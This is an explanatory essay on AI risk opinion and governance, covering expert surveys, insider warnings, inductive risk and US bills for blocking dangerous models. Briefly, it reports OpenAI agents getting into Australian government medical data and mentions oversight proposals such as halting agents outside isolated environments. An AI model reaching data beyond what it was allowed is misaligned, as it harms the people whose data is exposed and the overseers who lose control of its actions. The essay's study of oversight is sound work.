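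Experts disagree about which harms from AI matter most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose their three greatest concerns for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was chosen by only 26.8% of them, about twice the 12.5% expected if they had chosen at random.

Researchers are much more hopeful about AI than the public. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of researchers thought the benefits matched or outweighed the risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. Over a third of the public, but fewer than 1% of researchers, did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives. Both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is rough because the researchers came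 from 92 countries, although those in Britain gave similar answers to the rest.

Researchers may expect more benefits than the public does because they know what the technology can do, or because enthusiasts are more likely to become AI researchers. Their agreement with the public about harms is more informative, because it counts against the idea that the public worries only because it doesn't understand AI.

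The two groups' views on how fast AI should develop may also be converging. In the 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, four in ten researchers said AI should not develop as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should (Tech Brew, 2025). By November 2026, more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The two surveys used different questions and respondents, so some of the apparent change may not be real.

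Americans hold similar views. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. A September CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

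Most of the public can't judge whether a particular model is safe, but these polls show that a company's worried researchers aren't alone in their fears, so the company can't dismiss them as a fringe.

### Money, careers and motivated reasoning

A researcher who owns shares in an AI company has a financial reason to believe that AI will advance quickly, that her employer will benefit, and that the work is safe enough to continue. Before Anthropic's shares began trading, Nolan reported that the company's valuation could approach $2 trillion. At that valuation, an employee who owned a millionth of the company would have shares worth $2 million.

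Her interest therefore pushes her to predict that AI will do a lot and cause little harm. This makes her more believable when she warns of a danger than when she denies one, unless the warning also serves as marketing. Jacob Coxon's warning is easier to trust in this respect because he gave up shares before making it.

It is harder to establish how strongly money affects opinions. Tech Brew reported that 25% of researchers in industry thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public, while academics sided with the public. The difference is in the direction one would expect if money affected opinions, but it is small, and people who already held that opinion may have been more willing to take a job in industry.

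Researchers can also deceive themselves when no money is involved. Psychologists call judging evidence by whether one would like the conclusion motivated reasoning. Yoshua Bengio's account of his own case is useful because he was a university professor. He stood to lose research he loved and the belief that his life's work had been good for the world. Requiring experts to disclose their shareholdings would not have revealed these motives.

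Safety researchers may be biased towards overestimating the danger of AI, because their salaries, reputations and friendships may all depend on AI being dangerous. Bengio now runs a non-profit that exists to make AI safer, and it would be as awkward for him to decide now that the danger is small as it once was to decide that it was large. His admission that he resisted the earlier conclusion is good evidence that clever people can avoid an unwelcome conclusion for years, but it doesn't show which conclusion is correct.

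### Selection and social pressure

People who fear AI are more likely to work on making it safe, so a safety team may be worried even if nobody on it has learned anything alarming. If 100 out of 1,000 researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 50% and the other 900 put it at 5%, the average estimate is 9.5%. If the worried ones are nine times as likely to join a safety team, they will make up half of it, and the team's average will be 27.5%.

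The difference was even larger for a real audience at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event about existential risk from AI gave an average estimate of 50.5% before it started, while AI researchers had averaged 16.2% on nearly the same question. Much of the difference is probably because the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, though the question also differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime.

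Safety teams may also be worried because studying the problem has taught them that it is serious. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This could be because knowledge causes concern or because concerned people read more. To tell which, someone would have to follow researchers who had never considered the subject and record how their views changed as they learned about it.

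Social pressure affects what people are willing to say. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, the companies' public statements understate how worried their leaders are.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes how the AI winters taught university researchers to value rigorous results over predictions. That habit is healthy when a field has been promising too much, but it also makes people slow to mention dangers they can't yet demonstrate. The paper also describes researchers who expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task before long, yet seem to live as they did before. They may not know what else to do, or may not fully believe what they say.

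Inside a safety group, social pressure can favour pessimism. A newcomer who thinks the risk is 1% may find it easier to keep quiet than to argue with colleagues who have built their careers around a much higher estimate. None of the surveys measures this directly.

### Hubinger's 10% and Marks's senior colleagues

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, which is fairly ordinary among published estimates, though many people thought it extreme. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with Bengio at 20% and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10–25%. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave at least 10% and called it "ridiculously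 high". Some of these people mean extinction, while others include a permanent loss of human power, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

Hubinger's estimate is unusual mainly because it covers only ten years. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1.05% a year if the risk is constant. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the average estimate in a 2023 survey as 14.4% over a hundred years, or about 0.16% a year. Hubinger's yearly risk is nearly seven times as high, and at that rate the chance over a century would be 65%. He may well think the danger is greatest in the next few years, when companies first build systems smarter than people, and much lower afterwards. But most survey respondents were not thinking of the next decade, so their estimates do not directly support his.

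Nobody can score an estimate like this. If humanity survives until 2036, that won't show whether a 10% estimate of extinction was right or wrong, since the estimate already made survival nine times as likely as extinction. And nobody can count how often similar civilisations have survived. The number is Hubinger's degree of belief, and his reasons for it matter more than whether he says 8% or 15%.

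Agreement between estimates doesn't show that they are reliable. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* asked AI models from many developers the survey's extinction question, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models agree far more closely than researchers do, probably because they learned from much the same text. People who work in the same building and read the same essays can also agree without having checked anything independently.

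Personal estimates at least rule out some views, since someone who sincerely gives a 10% chance of extinction can't also think the danger is too small to justify any precautions. When a company's alignment lead gives that figure, his employer owes the public an explanation of why it carries on. Marks offered one, citing commercial pressure and less responsible rivals.

Marks also claims that more senior employees at Anthropic are more concerned. Anthropic could check this by surveying its staff anonymously and comparing the answers by rank. Until it does, the claim rests on one manager's impression of the people he meets.

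If the pattern is real, senior staff may be more worried because they see more evidence. They could also have been worried from the start, since people concerned about AI safety founded Anthropic and hired others who shared their view. Or junior staff may be just as worried but less willing to tell a team leader. Only the first explanation would give outsiders a new reason for alarm. And if Alexander is right that experts outside the companies are just as worried, then what insiders see adds little to insiders' worry.

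### What insiders know, and how much it should count

Company researchers know some important things before anyone else. They can use models that nobody outside the company has seen. They know how much AI is speeding up their own work, how often a training run goes wrong, and whether safety staff got the time they asked for. An honest employee is a better source on these matters than any professor, but has no comparable advantage in predicting how Congress will react, what a Chinese company will do, or whether society could recover from a disaster.

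Even experts' judgements about AI can be hard for others to interpret. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who has worked on alignment both at OpenAI and for the US government, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). A reader would want to know whether he had learned something new or had reconsidered public facts. The reader can examine public facts too, but if he had learned something confidential, he might not be free to disclose it.

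An insider's warning should change an outsider's mind less if she would have been likely to give it even about a safe system. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 5% chance that a company's new system is seriously dangerous, and then an employee says she is alarmed. Employees like her would be alarmed by a dangerous system 80% of the time and by a safe one 40% of the time, because worried people tend to take such jobs. The outsider's estimate should rise to (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.4), or 9.5%. If she would have been alarmed by a safe system 70% of the time, it should rise only to 5.7%.

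When two employees give the same warning, the second adds less evidence than the first if both saw the same test, and almost none if one persuaded the other. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks all worked at the same company and knew the same arguments, so their warnings are not independent evidence about the risk of extinction.

If insiders, such as a company's executives, would call a system safe whether or not it was, their reassurance gives the public no information. Statements that go against the speaker's interests or habits are more informative, such as when a capability researcher says that progress has become frightening, or a well-known pessimist says that a particular fear turned out to be wrong.

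Researchers could also make predictions that others can check, which would help outsiders judge how much weight to give their private knowledge. A company could ask staff to forecast how its next model will do on a set of tests, how much it will speed up their research, and how many serious incidents will occur within six months. It could deposit the forecasts with an outside body and publish them once the results are known. Confidential details would stay confidential, and after a few rounds the public would know which insiders had been right.

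## Who should have the authority to decide

With better forecasts, people would know more accurately how large a risk is, but they would still have to decide whether to accept it. If researchers estimate that a model has a 2% chance of causing serious harm, calling that chance low enough is a judgement about which outcomes matter and who should have to face them. Researchers who are good at estimating a risk have no obvious right to accept it on everyone else's behalf, although they often make part of that judgement without noticing.

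### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that the strength required depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

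Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports 2% still has to accept a claim, namely that the evidence is good enough to say 2% rather than 4%.

Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that value judgments arise even when scientists classify their data. She described pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers to learn whether dioxins cause cancer, and counted different numbers of tumours. Classifying a borderline slide as a tumour makes regulators more likely to restrict a harmless chemical, while classifying it as healthy makes them more likely to permit a dangerous one. Douglas later added that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands but must never replace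 evidence.

AI evaluators also have to judge borderline cases. OpenAI's staff, for example, may have to set the score at which a model counts as dangerous. If they set it too low, they delay harmless models, and if they set it too high, they let dangerous ones through. Whoever chooses the score partly decides how much risk the public will bear, even though the choice looks technical.

### Two people who agree on a 2% risk

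Suppose a new model would help scientists find drugs, and a doctor and a water engineer both accept that releasing it has a 2% chance of causing serious harm. Call the benefit of a safe release B, the badness of the harm H, and the chance of harm p. Releasing the model is better than shelving it if

(1 − p) × B > p × H

At 2%, that means the harm must be less than 0.98 / 0.02 = 49 times as bad as the benefit is good.

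The doctor, who watches patients die for lack of treatments, thinks the harm would be 20 times as large as the benefit, B. With B set at 1, she values release at 0.98 − 0.02 × 20 = +0.58, so she would release the model. The engineer, thinking about what a cyberattack could do to a city's water, puts the harm at 100 times the benefit. He values release at 0.98 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02, so he would not release it.

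More testing might not settle their disagreement, which would persist at any estimated chance of harm between 1/101 (about 1%) and 1/21 (about 4.8%). The doctor would change her mind only if the estimate rose above that range, and the engineer only if it fell below. They might also disagree about fairness, since the patients who gain and the households who lose are different people. If the harm is human extinction, some people would reject the calculation because they think nobody has the right to take that gamble for others.

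### Letting the builders decide

AI companies know their systems best and can act fastest. They can also argue that a company's mistake affects its own products, whereas a bad government rule binds everyone. If companies judge risks differently, customers can choose between them.

But knowing how a model works does not help anyone judge how much a city should value its water supply. The company also receives much of the benefit and bears only some of the harm. Suppose its executives accept the engineer's figure of 100 but expect the company to pay for a tenth of any damage. To the company, the harm is then only 10 times as bad as the benefit, so release is worth 0.98 − 0.02 × 10 = +0.78. The executives can therefore share the engineer's values and still release the model. Full legal liability would correct this for ordinary accidents, but no company could pay for the worst ones.

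Jasper Jackson, a journalist at Transformer, made the best-known version of this objection after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over poor alignment tests. Jackson credited OpenAI with making the right call but called it "negligent and naive" to rely on any private company for such decisions. He argued that even if OpenAI kept behaving sensibly, Anthropic might take advantage of a delay, and Google, SpaceXAI and Meta had strong reasons to release their own models quickly despite safety concerns. He wanted governments to assess models and decide whether they were safe enough to release.

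A reader commented under the article that only OpenAI could decide not to release the model, since OpenAI had created it. It is reasonable for that decision to be final, because it would be absurd to make a company sell a model it considers dangerous. Jackson's argument is stronger if it applies only to decisions to release a model, which affect people who had no part in them. If OpenAI's executives had released GPT-6.1 despite the test results, no law would have required approval from anyone outside the company.

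### Letting elected governments decide

Voters bear the risk, and they can remove a government that handles it badly. Senator Adam Schiff called himself "far from an expert" when he urged Congress to act (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*), but a legislator can ask researchers how likely harm is and still be the right person to decide how much danger her constituents should face. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) similarly asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government instead of the companies. It was joined by organisations ranging from Consumer Reports to FAR.AI, which does AI safety research.

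The main objection to government control is that governments can be ignorant or arbitrary, or have a stake in the decision. The Pentagon, for instance, wanted fewer restrictions on Anthropic's models than Anthropic did. When the Commerce Department shut down two of the company's models in June 2026, it had to "awkwardly use an export law", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Supporters of government control can answer that this is a reason to pass a proper law that states the grounds for blocking a model and provides a right of appeal.

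An elected government represents its own citizens, but AI developed in its country can affect people elsewhere. OpenAI's agents got into Australian government medical data, for example, and Australians cannot vote in American elections. An American government would still represent far more of the people at risk than OpenAI's board does, but only an international agreement could represent those in other countries.

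### Letting technical regulators decide

Ministers do not have time to examine every model, so a legislature could set the standard and let a specialist agency apply it, as it does with medicines. The agency's staff could assess the evidence as competently as a company's researchers, and their pay would not depend on when a model launches.

An agency can do this only if it has enough capable people. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology concluded that a plan relying on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would have real force only once CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. This is a reason to fund the agency before relying on it, but AI companies would be bidding for the same staff.

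Legislators can also pass the value judgement to the agency by writing a vague standard. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July draft from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, refers to "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". If Congress does not define what is acceptable, technical staff will have to decide. The draft partly answers the question by defining catastrophic risk with the same casualty and dollar thresholds as California's SB 53. Public consultation on the agency's rules could settle some of the rest.

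### Letting citizens decide directly

The Asilomar biologists set rules for genetic engineering without the public, but a board of ordinary residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, soon showed it could judge the same research. An Irish assembly of 99 citizens, chosen to resemble the population, took on a harder question in 2016 and 2017, when it heard evidence on abortion and recommended changing the constitution. About two-thirds of voters approved the change in 2018. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot, though Anthropic kept control over how it used them.

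The case for such assemblies is based on consent. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw a comparison with medicine, where "a yes only counts if a no was possible", and note that few people have been asked about the AI in their hospital, bank or court.

An assembly takes months, however, and a company may release several models in that time. Citizens wouldn't have to judge each one if they decided how bad a type of harm is compared with the benefits and a regulator applied their answer. If an assembly agreed with the engineer's ratio of 100 to 1, for example, the regulator would refuse any similar model with more than about a 1% chance of that harm. A harder problem is that the organisers can steer an assembly by choosing the experts and the questions. Letting opposing sides each choose some of the experts would help.

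Dividing the decision among several groups seems better than giving it all to one. Legislators and citizens can decide how much risk is acceptable, and a regulator can apply that standard to a particular model. Whoever is closest to a system needs the power to stop it in an emergency. Researchers supply the risk estimates, but someone outside their team should approve the thresholds a model must meet.

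### The three measures in "Who Can Say No?"

Rosenbacke and colleagues want to begin moving authority out of the companies without waiting for a law. They propose three measures.

First, a named person would be responsible for each consequential decision. Before acting, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse it. A supervisor would read the full record. The public would see a summary without the challengers' names, so that junior staff could object safely. If something went wrong, reviewers would judge the decision by what people knew at the time. Judging only the outcome would encourage people to avoid difficult decisions, much as a surgeon might refuse the sickest patients to keep his death rate down.

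The record would also include AI agents, because an agent keeps following an instruction after the person who gave it has moved on. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needed, and a date on which it would stop unless someone renewed it.

The second measure is an independent supervisor inside each company. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators access. Rosenbacke and colleagues would add independent funding, from a pool that all the companies pay into, and the authority to halt any action on a short published list. The list might include starting a very large training run, releasing a very capable model, or letting agents work outside an isolated test environment. The supervisor would first raise a concern with a named senior person, then with the board, and then with an outside body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the authority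 to halt these actions would not report to the chief executive.

The third measure is to publish how long the company took to build each model and how long an independent team took to finish a review that it had defined in advance. These times do not show that a model is safe, since a long review can be a bad one, but comparing them can reveal what Rosenbacke and colleagues call review debt, which builds up when a company starts the next model before anyone has resolved the questions about the last. If a company finishes a model every eight weeks and its reviewers need ten weeks for each, the reviewers fall one more model behind every 40 weeks. The company would therefore also publish a rule stating which checks it must complete before taking the next step.

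### What fifty older mechanisms can show

Rosenbacke and colleagues support their proposals with a table of fifty older mechanisms, including the football referee, quarantine, the Roman veto and the car recall. They tag each one with the question or measure it illustrates. The table shows that the basic ideas are old and workable, but it also includes failures. Enron paid its auditor millions of dollars, and an American regulator let Boeing check much of its own 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. Both cases support the demand that companies not pay or control whoever checks them.

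The table cannot show how often such mechanisms succeed. Rosenbacke and colleagues chose examples to illustrate their principles and ranked the examples by how familiar they are to a general reader. They did not code whether each mechanism worked or look for similar ones that societies abandoned. They say the examples are not evidence that the arrangements would transfer to AI.

The table does not support one of the paper's conclusions. The paper says that "almost every one" of the mechanisms "began as one rule at one point", adopted by one party without waiting for others, and takes this as a reason for a single company to go first. The table has no column for how each mechanism began, and several entries suggest otherwise. British companies began publishing their accounts under an Act of Parliament in 1844, and American car recalls are traced to a law of 1966. A parliament may act alone,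 but its rule binds everyone, unlike a rule that one AI company adopts. American and Soviet missile inspections required an agreement between the two rivals.

The best example for supporters of self-regulation is the New York clearing house, through which banks supervised one another before the United States had a central bank. Its members could enforce that supervision by suspending or expelling a bank that failed an inspection. AI companies have no association from which expulsion would hurt a member as much.

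### Is publication enough to start with?

For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies only to publish who holds each power, a summary of each decision, the two times, and the rule for going ahead. The supervisor's contract and a law would come later. They argue that a company could publish all this within a week, without revealing technical secrets or slowing down, so it would lose little by going first.

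OpenAI has tried part of this by publishing who makes its release decisions. That helped outsiders criticise the arrangement but gave them no power to block a release.

A decision record for GPT-6.1 would probably have added useful information by showing whether anyone at OpenAI disagreed with shelving the model. A record might have done less to prevent the Hugging Face breach. Staff thought the research model was too weak to need monitoring, so they might not have considered the decision to run it unmonitored important enough to record. If they had recorded it, someone would have had to sign it, and a colleague might have questioned it.

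Publication has more effect when someone can act on what is published. California, for example, can act when a large developer breaks its own published framework. Rosenbacke and colleagues hope that investors and customers will also refuse to fund or buy from companies that give poor answers. They concede that if customers don't care, the first company to publish will pay for better governance and get nothing in return. They also want a small independent body to say publicly which answers are adequate, but nobody has founded one.

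Publication is therefore a sensible first step, mainly because it takes few resources and provides information that later rules can use. It would not shift authority by itself, since the same executives could still approve the same release. The paper discloses that three of its four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions.

### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals in the US Congress would shift authority to the government by law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models.

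| Proposal | How the government could block a model | Who would test it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The new regulator could block a dangerous model | Independent verification organisations | Original in House committees since July, revised version now proposed |
| MONITOR Act | Release would require approval | Independent verification organisations | Announced for introduction in the Senate on December 3 |
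| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary could block a release or issue an emergency halt | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23 with four co-sponsors. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought the draft had the best federal safety framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state AI laws. None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws. Trahan's revised version has no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

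The proposals differ most in what happens when the evidence is unclear. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get officials' permission before selling a model, while a law that only lets officials block models would allow the sale unless they act. If officials can't decide whether a 2% risk is too high, the model stays off the market under the first rule, as the engineer wants, and goes on sale under the second, as the doctor wants. Congress would therefore be making a value judgement about inductive risk by choosing which side has to prove its case.

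Researchers would mainly be testers under all three bills. The SAFE AI Act would place them inside the companies as government evaluators, who would examine models before internal use and again before release. Under the other two bills, they would work for outside verification organisations. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these organisations, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

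In a statement that Capitol Releases reproduced, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, argues that a competitive market of verifiers can adapt faster than fixed rules. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that government testing could be both faster and more independent, because there are only about five frontier companies. The institute's argument is more convincing because a private verifier with so few customers could hardly afford to lose one.

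The SAFE AI Act would give officials the most power. CAISI could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. When the three sponsors released their outline, one of them, Representative Sara Jacobs, said that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). But how fast AI should advance is as much a political question as a technical one, so Congress would need to give CAISI some guidance on the purpose of the limits.

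The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 in November. At that rate, it could release about nine more models before those measures applied.

The companies are also trying to influence the law. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it already was. A company that helps write the rules can keep much of its authority even after a regulator takes over the formal decision.

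None of the three proposals is law. Any bill the current Congress has not passed when it ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah.
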